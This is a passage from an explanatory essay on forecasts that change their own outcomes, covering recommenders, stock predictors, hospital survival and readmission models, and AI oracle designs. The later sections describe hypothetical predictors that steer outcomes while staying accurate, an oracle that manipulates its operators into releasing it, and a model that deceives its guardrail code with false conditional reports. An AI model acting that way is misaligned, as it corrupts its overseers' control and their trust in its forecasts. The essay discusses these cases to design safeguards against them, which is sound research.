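Users may also react to how they think a predictor learns. Someone who enjoys a silly song might skip it so that a music service doesn't recommend more like it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they built.

Half of the 750 participants heard that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. The other half heard only that the study was about people's musical tastes in general. After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the system learned what they liked and then listened to more songs. One description emphasized the buttons for liking and disliking a song, another emphasized the time spent listening, and the third emphasized neither. The descriptions had no effect on which songs the player offered, so differences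 in behavior had to come from what participants believed.

Participants who thought the system learned mainly from likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who thought it learned mainly from listening time. Some may just have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. But promising participants recommendations also changed their behavior on almost every measure, which suggests that many were trying to get better songs. In an earlier draft, Cen and colleagues reported that 60 percent of those promised recommendations said they had adapted their behavior for this reason.

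Nearly half of all participants said they did the same on real platforms. Some kept separate accounts for different moods or used a private browsing window to hide what they were watching. People probably react less strongly when nobody has just explained the algorithm to them, so the figure of 1.9 may be too high for everyday use.

The response function of a recommender therefore depends on what people believe about its training as well as on what it recommends. If a company that had always trained its recommender on likes announced a switch to listening time, some users would start skipping songs they enjoy. The company's old records would then be a poor guide to how people listen, even if the new system recommended the same songs. Old weather records don't have this problem, because rain doesn't depend on how forecasts are made.

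## Observations of forecasts in markets and medicine

An experimenter can show a forecast to one voter and hide it from another, but if a financial forecast moves a share price, every trader faces the new price. Economists therefore compare returns before and after a forecast became public. Hospitals could experiment with their forecasts, but hiding a useful warning from some patients' doctors might harm those patients.

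### Stock predictors after publication

Finance journals have published many traits that seem to predict which shares will do well, such as a recent rise in price. Anyone can read an article and buy shares with the traits it describes, which can make the forecast wrong. Suppose a share costs $100 and a trait suggests that it will be worth $105 in a year. If readers immediately bid the price up to $103, the share will rise by just under 2 percent over the year instead of 5 percent. Their buying has made the forecast of the return wrong, though the forecast of the price is still right.

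McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 predictors from 80 studies. For each predictor, they calculated the monthly return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest, a bet that the first group would outperform the second. The return averaged 0.582 percent a month over the periods the original studies covered.

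Returns could fall after publication because readers traded on the finding, or because the original pattern was luck. Researchers who search through enough data will find some patterns that are only luck, and these disappear in new data whether or not anyone publishes them. To separate the two explanations, McLean and Pontiff used the gap between the end of a study's data and its publication, which averaged 56 months. Patterns due to luck should already have disappeared during that gap, when few traders would have known about the finding.

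Compared with the original data, returns were 26 percent lower in the gap before publication and 58 percent lower afterward. The study uses the difference of 32 percentage points to estimate the effect of trading on the published research. It treats this estimate as a minimum, because some traders may have read drafts before publication and caused part of the earlier decline.

Trading also became cheaper over these decades, which could have lowered returns on all predictors. When McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor only with others in the same month, returns were 0.179 percentage points lower between the end of the original study's sample and publication, and 0.310 points lower after publication. That makes the additional decline after publication about 23 percent of the original return, instead of 32 percent.

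Other changes suggest that traders learned from the articles. After publication, short sellers increased their bets against shares with low predicted returns, relative to those with high predicted returns. The predictor's returns also began to move more closely with those of other published predictors, and less closely with those of predictors not yet published. The response was slow, and the predictor's returns fell little further in the first two years after publication.

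Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, give a reason to doubt that publication explains so much of the decline in predictors' returns. They mechanically searched 29,000 simple ratios from company accounts for ones that had predicted returns in the same periods as about 200 predictors published in journals. After those periods, the published predictors kept 53 percent of their original returns and the ratios from the search kept 51 percent.

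However, the search found many of the same themes as the journals, such as company investment and share issues, so traders who read the journals could have reduced the returns on both sets of findings. On average, the ratios that were strongest in data from 1963 to 1980 did not weaken until after 2004, when their returns fell to about 40 percent of the earlier level. Chen and colleagues note that other researchers have attributed the later decline in returns to both the internet and academic publications.

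*Why and how systematic strategies decay* also has difficulty separating the effect of publication from luck. The year of publication alone explains 30 percent of the variation in how much predictors' risk-adjusted returns declined, which fits either explanation. The other important variables point to patterns that were partly luck. Publication probably lowered returns, but by less than the full 58 percent, and perhaps by less than 32 percent.

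### AI signals and crowded trades

Studies of AI-based trading often measure success by the Sharpe ratio, which is an investment's return above the risk-free rate, divided by how much its returns vary. Levmore puts the ratio at about 0.5 for the S&P 500 share index and 0.79 over forty years for Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway.

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) had GPT-4 classify headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. They then simulated buying shares after good news and selling them short after bad news. The strategy's Sharpe ratio was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. They call the decline suggestive evidence that prices were absorbing news faster as more people used language models. But more than half of the decline came between the 2021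 and 2022 figures, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 30, 2022, so ChatGPT's users can't have caused most of it.

Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, studied the part of the news about a company that could not have been predicted from its known characteristics. This "pure news" helped predict returns up to 18 months ahead. According to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), the Sharpe ratio of their strategy fell from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 after 2018, as suitable language models became widely available. Didisheim and colleagues attribute this to crowding, in which many investors make the same trade and use up the profit.

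Falling returns alone are weak evidence of crowding. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) notes that changes in risk or trading costs, or chance, can produce the same pattern. A more direct sign would be that the returns of funds using AI move together. But *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports an average correlation of 0.021 between two AI-driven hedge funds, compared with 0.124 between two other funds with the same general strategy.

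AI-driven funds beat other funds by about half a percentage point a month before 2017, but after that the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, even for early adopters. These funds held only about $12 billion in 2024, so if crowding did erode their advantage, most of it probably came from investors outside these funds.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, calculate how fast crowding could erode a trading signal. If the signal fades at a rate $\theta$ per month without AI, and AI trading adds $\delta$, its half-life is

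$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{\theta + \delta}.$$

The paper sets $\theta$ at 0.012, which gives signals a half-life of about 58 months, and estimates that AI has cut this to 18 months. For that to be true, AI trading would have to erode signals more than twice as fast as everything else combined. The paper tests its model on simulated funds, so the 18-month figure follows from the model's assumptions rather than from observation.

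Crowding can also turn a self-defeating forecast into a self-fulfilling one. If many funds hold the same shares and one has to sell, the falling price may force others to sell too. Meng and Chen cite research on August 2007, when funds that traded on quantitative models sold similar holdings at the same time and suffered extreme losses. McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* warns that funds using the same two or three language models could converge on the same positions. Its example is the summer of 2025, when funds that buy some shares and short others lost an estimated 4 percent while the market rose 8 percent. That episode illustrates crowding but doesn't show that language models caused it.

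### When a market oracle is wrong because people listen

In a 2026 essay, Levmore considers a forecaster whom the whole market watches, using Buffett as the main example. Suppose Buffett buys a share at $30 and the purchase raises its price to $33. Levmore argues that buying at $33 can still be rational for others, because Buffett chose this company over many others and probably expects a gain of more than 10 percent. As they buy, the price rises further, which makes the forecast come true. If the company's earnings later disappoint, the price will fall.

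A forecast is more likely to defeat itself when investors' money pays for new projects instead of existing shares. In Levmore's example, Buffett announces that private equity (investment in companies that are not traded on a stock exchange) is overvalued. Some investors stay away, so private-equity funds have less money to invest. If the fund managers can tell good prospects from bad ones, they drop the worst first, and the average return on the rest goes up.

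For instance, ten possible investments of equal size might return 14 percent, 13 percent and so on down to 5 percent, for an average of 9.5 percent. If Buffett forecasts 9.5 percent and half the money leaves, the funds keep the best five investments and earn 12 percent. The forecast would have been right if nobody had heard it, but people who see only the result will think less of Buffett's judgment.

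A warning about a bank has the opposite effect from a warning about private equity, because each depositor who withdraws money leaves less cash for the others and gives them more reason to withdraw too. When an investor leaves private equity, the average return improves for those who remain, so they have more reason to stay.

Levmore's argument requires investors who are rational but not "hyperrational". Hyperrational investors would foresee returns rising after the warning and keep their money in private equity. Levmore also expects the effect to disappear with repetition, as investors learn to anticipate it. The essay doesn't measure the effect, and Levmore doubts that anyone could isolate it from everything else that changes private-equity returns. Levmore attributes the recent fall in those returns to the industry's growth, which forced funds to accept weaker prospects, rather than to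 a forecast.

### A survival model that stays accurate while patients die

Far fewer people see a hospital's forecasts than see Buffett's, but those people decide how to treat the patient. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a survival model can stay accurate after a hospital starts using it, even though its use harms some patients. They studied treatments that doctors reserve for patients with a good forecast because the treatment is either scarce or too burdensome to give to someone who will probably die anyway.

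In an invented example, a hospital has 100 cancer patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing ones. Treatment raises the survival rate from 60 to 80 percent for patients with slow-growing tumors and from 20 to 40 percent for those with fast-growing tumors. The hospital has always treated everyone, so a model trained on its records correctly forecasts survival rates of 80 percent for the first group and 40 percent for the second. The hospital then decides to treat only patients whose forecast is above 50 percent.

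| | Before the rule | After the rule | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast survival, fast-growing tumors | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Actual survival, fast-growing tumors | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average squared error | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Survivors out of 200 | 120 | 100 | 100 |

AUC, a common measure of medical models, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect model scores 1.

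Twenty more patients die under the rule, yet both measures of accuracy improve. AUC rises because withholding treatment widens the difference in survival between the two groups. The squared error falls even though the forecast for fast-growing tumors is now 20 points too high, because those patients' deaths have become easier to predict. When the hospital retrains the model, the forecast falls to 20 percent and is correct again. The hospital can't detect the mistake from the new records, because they include no treated patients with fast-growing tumors.

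If a hospital group tried the rule at one site, kept treating everyone at another, and then adopted the practice of the site with the more accurate forecasts, it would choose the harmful rule.

The general result covers hospitals that previously made the same treatment decision for everyone and now base it on a yes-or-no trait, such as whether a tumor grows fast. If the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival, the model's AUC cannot fall when the hospital starts using the model, but patients who lose a treatment that would have helped them are worse off.

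A hospital could instead check calibration, for example whether 40 percent of the patients given a 40 percent chance of survival do survive. This would catch the problem before retraining. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model fits the old records perfectly and is still calibrated after its release, using it has made no difference to survival. Either doctors treated the same patients as before, or the treatment had no effect on those whose care changed. A hospital that insisted on good calibration before and after release would therefore reject every model that had helped its patients.

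Proofs that a forecast can change what it predicts don't measure how often this happens. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, cites medical research in which self-fulfilling forecasts used in resuscitation decisions affected survival. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar problem that could arise with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital never offered ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10 percent, doctors might not notice when better machines had made it worthwhile for those patients.

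A forecast can keep people from learning whether it was right, even if it causes no deaths. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes among self-fulfilling prophecies predictions that change only how an outcome comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment because they predict a patient will die, and the patient would have died anyway, the prediction did not change the outcome. But the death doesn't show whether the treatment would have failed, so it should not count as evidence that the prediction was right.

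### Readmission warnings that prevent what they predict

Hospitals use models to predict which discharged patients will soon be readmitted. A high predicted risk may prompt a nurse to call or arrange a follow-up visit, which can prevent the readmission. Fybish and Susnjak use these models as their main example of a self-defeating prediction.

Suppose that without follow-up, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would be readmitted. A model that forecasts these rates correctly has an AUC of 0.66. If follow-up lowers the high-risk patients' rate to 10 percent, both groups are readmitted equally often and the AUC falls to 0.5, the same as random guessing. The warnings have prevented 20 readmissions, but the model now looks useless. Retraining on the new records could then lead the hospital to stop the follow-up, as in Hudson's intensive-care example.

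Doctors would usually want a forecast of high risk to lead to treatment that proves it wrong, and a forecast of low risk to come true. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin discuss a pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, because hospitals had always sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had trusted the model and treated these patients as outpatients, more would have died, and the forecasts of low risk would have been wrong.

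Those deaths would at least have alerted the doctors. Zezulka and Genin consider self-fulfilling forecasts of high risk more insidious, because people can mistake their accuracy for proof that the outcome was unavoidable. In Swiss records, they found that unemployed workers at high risk of staying unemployed were less likely to get places in the most effective training programs, although they stood to benefit most. A model trained on those records would predict poor prospects for them, and an employment office that used it to ration training could keep its predictions accurate.

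### Separating knowledge from influence

When someone compares a forecast with what happened, they see only the total error. Let $q_0$ be what the outcome would have been if nobody had released or used the forecast $p$. With the response function $f$, the total error splits into two parts:

$$f(p) - p = (q_0 - p) + \big(f(p) - q_0\big).$$

The difference $q_0 - p$ is the error in the forecaster's knowledge, and $f(p) - q_0$ is the forecast's influence.

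| | Forecast | Outcome without release | Outcome after release | Error in knowledge | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock predictors, monthly return | 0.582% | 0.432% | 0.245% | −0.150 | −0.187 |
| Survival model, fast-growing tumors | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 | −20 |
| The same model after retraining | 20% | 40% | 20% | +20 | −20 |
| Readmission model, high risk | 30% | 30% | 10% | 0 | −20 |

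The retrained survival model appears perfectly accurate because its effect on outcomes cancels its error. The row for stocks uses McLean and Pontiff's estimates and assumes that, without publication, the gap would have stayed the same as it was before publication. Their estimate of publication's influence is only as reliable as that assumption.

A forecaster can measure the error in its knowledge directly by writing forecasts down and keeping them secret until the outcome is known. Levmore recommends testing market oracles this way over many forecasts, while checking that the oracles haven't given different predictions to different audiences. A hospital can do the same with a hold-out set, a group of patients whose care the model does not influence. Fybish and Susnjak caution that this raises ethical problems, since those patients lose any benefit of the model's warnings. Some AI safety researchers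 would train predictors similarly, by scoring only answers that nobody reads.

The hospital can measure the forecasts' influence by showing doctors the forecasts for a random half of patients and hiding the rest. With 100 high-risk patients in each half, readmission rates of 30 and 10 percent would differ by more than three times the standard error of the difference. The experiment may still underestimate the influence, because doctors who have seen many forecasts may start to treat similar patients the same way even when the forecast is hidden. Randomizing whole hospitals instead of patients would reduce this problem but require many hospitals.

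King and Mertens recount a 1968 experiment in which researchers told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to "bloom" intellectually. The researchers had actually chosen these pupils, about 20 percent of the children, at random. Eight months later, those pupils had gained more on an IQ test than the others. Because the choice was random, the forecasts could have come true only through their effect on the teachers or by luck. King and Mertens also cite a later review that cautions against exaggerating the size of such effects.

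*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests a cheaper approach that uses existing records. Developers could give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions had influenced, and might be able to identify cases where doctors saw no AI prediction or treated the patient despite a pessimistic one. But doctors who treat despite a pessimistic prediction may have noticed signs of strength that the model missed, so those patients' survival could make the treatment look more effective than it is.

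Zezulka and Genin propose that the model forecast potential outcomes, one for each available decision, much like Hudson's conditional forecasts. For the cancer patients, these would show that treatment raises survival by 20 percentage points in both groups, which the original forecasts of 80 and 40 percent did not show. However, the hospital had always treated everyone, so its records would contain no untreated patients, and it would need a trial or another hospital's data to make these forecasts.

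Fybish and Susnjak report that researchers have tested many of the proposed algorithms only on theoretical models or synthetic data, and they call for more studies of real cases. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* found a similar gap in medicine, where most studies of how a model's performance changes over time used research datasets instead of examining models in live use. One method in Fybish and Susnjak's review can detect whether a model caused a change in its own data, but developers would have to misclassify some cases on purpose, which a hospital could hardly justify. The review does not count how often developers withhold forecasts or randomize their release.

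## Designs that keep a predictor's influence out of its training

A forecast of a bank run can change whether the run happens once people read it, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. AI safety researchers have proposed two designs to keep this influence out of a predictor's training. The counterfactual oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so its answer can't affect the outcome it is scored on. The Scientist AI trains on a fixed archive, and ordinary code outside the predictor selects which forecast to release.

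### Scoring only unread answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) pessimistically assumes that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, maximizes its reward, and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it from their control. The following procedure removes the reward for giving such an answer.

1. Someone asks a question that events will settle, such as whether a bank will suffer a run this month.
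2. The oracle answers, and a random device occasionally hides the answer.
3. If the device does not hide it, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer.
4. If the device hides it, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the device hides the answer, and $q_0$ the real probability of a run when nobody reads a forecast. With $S(p,q)$ as the expected score, as before, the oracle's expected reward is

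$$\varepsilon\,S(p, q_0) + (1-\varepsilon)\cdot 0 = \varepsilon\,S(p, q_0).$$

The response function $f$ does not appear in the expected reward. A forecast that people read can still start a run, but its reward is zero whatever happens. Since $q_0$ doesn't depend on $p$ and the scoring rule is proper, the best forecast is $p = q_0$.

Suppose the bank from the earlier example has a 10 percent chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast. The table compares the expected quadratic scores for answers that people read and answers that nobody reads.

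| Forecast | Expected score if people read it | Expected score if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.820 | 0.82 |
| 60% | 0.520 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.820 | −0.46 |
| 100% | 0.892 | −0.80 |

An oracle scored on public answers would score best by announcing that a run is certain. The counterfactual oracle would score worst with that announcement and best by giving its honest estimate of 10 percent.

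*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same result in a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the oracle's answer only in the first copy. Arrows run from the answer into that copy, but only the second copy leads to the reward, so the oracle's influence on the world can't affect its reward.

The argument fails if a hidden answer can affect anything besides its own score. For example, an answer that could corrupt the automated scoring system would again give the oracle an incentive to manipulate. Hiding the answer may also have effects, as when depositors notice that the newspaper's usual forecast is missing. This changes $q_0$, but by the same amount whatever the oracle answered, so it gives no reason to prefer one answer over another.

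### The price of describing an unread world

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When the forecast was hidden, the companies' profits were 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When it was public, each company earned 70 percent of its usual profit plus 60 percent of the profit the network had predicted.

The network learned only from hidden rounds, and its error fell to zero in those rounds but not in public ones. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, the trained network predicted 6, and the company then earned 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the network's training did not push it toward that number. At the top of the list, a forecast of 25 led to a profit of 32.5.

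People who want a warning often want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks an oracle about future risks hopes the answers will be self-negating. In Hudson's intensive-care example, a counterfactual oracle would keep forecasting a 90 percent risk of death, because patients whose forecasts stay hidden get no extra care. The other patients would get that care, and 20 percent of them would die. The forecast would be badly wrong for them but very useful, and retraining would not make it flip back and forth.

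But hiding forecasts can do harm. If the hospital hid 5 percent of its forecasts, then out of 1,000 such patients, 50 would go without the extra care and about 45 of them would die, 35 more than if they had received it. Those 50 cases would give an estimate of the death rate without the extra care, with a standard error of about four percentage points. For rare events, there may be no hidden cases to learn from. An oracle that forecast one presidential election every four years, with a 1 percent chance of hiding each forecast, would be scored about once in 400 years. Asking many questions in the same hidden round helps, since the reward can be the sum of their scores, but all of the answers would come from one election.

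How much this matters depends on the kind of oracle. The one that Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine already understands the rules and maximizes its expected reward, so the possibility that its answer will be hidden is enough to make it answer honestly. A network that learns from its scores, like the one in their experiment, needs rounds in which its answers are actually hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which answers are hidden only in the model of the world that the system uses to choose them. Users would then get every answer, but nobody would observe what happens when an answer goes unread, so the forecasts could be no more accurate than the model is about that case.

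The operators also have to choose questions carefully. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if they still test the treatment when the answer is hidden. They also cannot respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question. If they published the second oracle's answer, the first would be scored in a world where people had read a forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits influence instead of keeping it out of the score. The oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe, and they read every one. It could still name a stock whose price rises because the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against asking questions where giving an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely.

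### Training the Scientist AI on a fixed dataset

The Scientist AI is a proposal from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific work is led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its central part is a predictor, $Q$, that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. $Q$ is trained only on a dataset that developers fix beforehand, so its answers don't have to stay hidden to keep them from influencing its training.

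The training target is the Bayesian posterior for that dataset. To define it, Bengio and colleagues start with a very broad range of causal explanations of the world, giving more weight to shorter ones, then reweight them by how well they explain the data. The loss is zero only if all of the predictor's answers match the resulting probabilities. The posterior can be wrong if the data are poor, but its definition doesn't refer to the effects the answers would have.

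Before training, a program would convert ordinary text into records of who said what. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat would become the true statement that a certain group made this claim in a certain year. The predictor would estimate whether the Earth is flat, along with other possible explanations for the claim. Proven theorems and direct measurements would enter the data as facts. Bengio and colleagues intend this to keep the predictor from imitating the people who wrote the text, including their drives and deceptions.

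They also ban developers from using the consequences of releasing a predictor's answers to reward the predictor, adjust it or choose between versions of it. The ban covers predicted consequences as well as observed ones, so it would exclude training a recommender on simulated users to maximize their later engagement.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose at the World Cup, and throws the game to be right. A predictor trained only on past matches is never rewarded for making its own prediction come true.

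Under this design the predictor can still learn about its own influence. Bengio and colleagues require it to treat a released forecast as an intervention rather than as evidence. If a newspaper's AI has published a 90 percent chance of a bank run, a reader might infer that the bank was already weak. An intervention sets the published number by hand, so the number can change what depositors do next but is not evidence about the bank's finances. The predictor therefore has to answer questions such as "If the newspaper published 90 percent, how likely would a run be?" Whenever training works through such a chain of events, no signal may pass back through the published forecast to the predictor.

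### Choosing between consistent forecasts

The answers to these questions amount to an estimate of the response function. For a question $y$ asked in a context $x$, a forecast $q$ is consistent if

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \text{do}(\text{release } q)\big).$$

The right side is the probability that the predictor gives to $y$ if $q$ is the released forecast. A consistent forecast is thus a fixed point of the response function as the predictor estimates it. There may be several fixed points or none. Ordinary code around the predictor, not the predictor itself, chooses between them. Bengio and colleagues call this code the scaffold, and it must follow explicit rules that people can audit.

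One permitted rule is to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of harm. The code also has a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the forecast is released and if the system gives no forecast. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and withholds the forecast if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. In the bank example, suppose the harm is a run and there is a 10 percent chance of one if the newspaper publishes nothing. The comparison then looks like this.

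| Released forecast | Consistent? | Chance of a run | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 10% | 0 |
| 60% | Yes | 60% | 2.6 |
| 90% | Yes | 90% | 4.4 |
| 100% | No | 94.6% | 5.1 |

With a threshold of 1, a forecast could raise the chance of a run from 10 percent to at most about 23 percent, so only the forecast of 10 percent would pass.

LawZero's earlier overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), suggested that the choice could instead ignore consequences, for instance by picking the forecast that is least definite about the future. If that means the forecast closest to 50 percent, the newspaper would publish 60 percent, and six in ten such banks would suffer a run. Preferring the safer forecast seems clearly better here, although someone must decide what counts as harm.

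When no forecast is consistent, Bengio and colleagues would let the code release the one that comes closest. In Hudson's hospital, that forecast is 70 percent, which a score-maximizing predictor would also choose, and it leaves the patients untreated. The guardrail would not block this forecast, because just as many patients would die if the hospital got no forecast. Designers could write a rule that released 80 percent to save the patients, but the system would then publish a number it had calculated to be wrong by 60 points. Conditional forecasts would avoid this dilemma.

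The guardrail's comparison also depends on silence being the cautious option. If the newspaper published forecasts for every bank but one, depositors might treat the omission as a warning about that bank. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis.

### A random walk that follows its forecast

The ban on training signals is a rule for developers, but Bengio and colleagues also define a mathematical version, using relabelings that swap possible futures. A relabeling must leave the past unchanged and preserve every probability of future events under the predictor's starting assumptions. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabeled counterpart alike. Such training cannot favor a predictor for bringing about one future rather than another if the two are interchangeable under the starting assumptions.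 Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior has this symmetry.

The main example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. The chance that it moves right equals the released forecast of that chance, within limits. The actual chance can't go below 25 percent or above 75 percent, so every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling.

A predictor could use this freedom to move the marker to position 10. It would forecast a 75 percent chance of a step right when the marker was below 10 and a 25 percent chance when it was above. Each forecast would be exactly right, so checking their accuracy could not reveal the steering.

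The symmetry can reveal it. If we swap left and right everywhere, including in the forecasts, we get an equally likely world. A predictor with the symmetry must satisfy

$$Q(\text{right} \mid z) = 1 - Q(\text{right} \mid -z)$$

at every position $z$. At zero, this forces a forecast of 50 percent. The table shows the forecasts of three predictors that steer.

| Marker's position | Steers toward 10 | Steers toward 0 | Steers toward 10 or −10, whichever is nearer |
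|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| −5 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 15 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The first predictor breaks the rule, which requires a forecast of 25 percent at −5 if the forecast at 5 is 75 percent. The same reasoning rules out steering toward any single point except zero. Zero is its own mirror image, so a predictor can pull the marker there from both sides and keep the symmetry. It can also pull toward 10 on one side as long as it pulls equally toward −10 on the other.

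In a second example, the positions form a ring and the marker starts at a random one. All positions are then equivalent, so the symmetry rules out steering toward any of them. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the situation has and on an assumption about the released forecasts, which in the first example is that all of them were equally likely beforehand.

Few real questions are this symmetrical. A bank run and a quiet month differ in their probability, causes and effects, and it is hard to see how anyone could swap them without changing the logic of the rest of the world. The mathematical symmetry therefore probably does little to keep a predictor from steering the bank toward a run. That protection has to come from the ban on training signals and the rule for choosing forecasts.

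### A bound on dangerous predictors

Even if training never rewards steering, it might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. They then group all possible predictors into bands with similar losses and prove that, at every step of training,

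$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when developers first set the parameters at random. $C$ is the largest factor by which training multiplies a band's share. After training, the share in each band is therefore at most $C \times R$. The overall chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, so it can't be higher than that either. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous at first and training multiplied the share by up to 1,000, that chance would be at most one in a million.

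Nobody knows the real values, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice. The paper argues that $R$ is small because a serious harm would need so much coordination. Suppose the predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require it to approve 100 dangerous replies to each. If it had a 1 percent chance of making each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio argues similarly in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with goals take up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

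The paper presents the chatbot figure only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. One fault can cause thousands of them at once. For example, an untrained network that gave nearly the same answer to every question would rate a chatbot's reply about as risky as silence, and might approve everything. Developers would not use such a network, but $R$ is the worst share in any band, including the high-loss bands where training begins. An appendix gives a version of the bound that treats each band separately, which would limit this problem.

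The argument that $C$ is small depends on the ban. Without a signal about consequences, training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only if they happened to share some other property that training favors. This argument is plausible, but it is not part of the proof.

The theorem also doesn't show by itself that a system is safe. It measures harm by the posterior's estimates, so a danger that the dataset doesn't reveal does not count. Even a perfect predictor might be unsafe if small risks accumulate. If 1,000 releases each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the effects added up, a one-in-a-million risk would rise to about 2 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk within the limit. They leave out misuse, honest mistakes and the interaction of several predictors.

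Experiments could show that the bound is useless for a particular design. Researchers could train many networks, search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses, and reject the claim that $R$ is small if they found many. Finding none would be weaker evidence that $R$ is small, because a search can easily miss rare, dangerous networks.

### Objections to the Scientist AI

Consequence-invariance is hard to verify from a predictor's behavior, as Bengio and colleagues concede. To show a violation, a tester would have to find a symmetry of the world and then show that the predictor's answers don't respect it. Bengio and colleagues hope instead to write a training objective that has the property by definition. Auditors could also inspect the training process, for instance by checking that no record or choice between versions used anything that happened after the model's release. But Bengio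 and colleagues have not shown that a process that passes this inspection also has the mathematical symmetry. They argue only the converse, that an objective that rewards particular futures would lack it.

Another difficulty is that the dataset can change between training runs. LawZero would let developers add the observed effects of released forecasts to the dataset and train a new predictor on it. The new predictor could learn from these effects without being rewarded for causing them. If the hospital's records show which forecasts doctors saw and what care they gave, the new predictor could also attribute the fall in deaths to the care, which naive retraining fails to do. In principle, one predictor could influence the world to make its successor's data easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that training doesn't reward this, since a predictor's loss depends only on the dataset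 it was trained on. That seems right for each training run, but it doesn't cover selection between runs, as when customers abandon one company's predictor for another with a better record.

A search process with its own aims might arise inside the network even though nothing rewarded it. Bengio and colleagues reply partly with the argument from rarity and partly with a second component, the Explainer, which states the reasons for a forecast in ordinary language. The predictor assigns a probability to each reason, and training penalizes reasons that don't fit together. A hidden plan would have to appear among the stated reasons or produce a consistent pattern of errors. They accept that a network may hold beliefs it never puts into words, and that their design only partly solves this problem.

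Such a process would have an opportunity to deceive the outer code. If the predictor falsely reported that publishing 10 percent would lead to a 30 percent chance of a run, and that publishing 60 percent would lead to a 70 percent chance, the code might find only one consistent forecast, 90 percent. It would publish that figure, and runs would follow at the predicted rate. As with conditional forecasts, nobody would see what would have happened if the code had published one of the rejected figures, but the Scientist AI's training never rewards the false reports.

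Honest errors on these questions may be more likely than lies. The counterfactual oracle is open to the objection that a predictor loses accuracy by ignoring its own effect. The Scientist AI avoids this objection only if it estimates people's reactions well. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem. The July paper suggests creating small, artificial situations where forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. It also assumes that the future will follow the same causal rules as the past. People may react differently to a famous AI than they did to earlier forecasters, and old records would contain little evidence of how.

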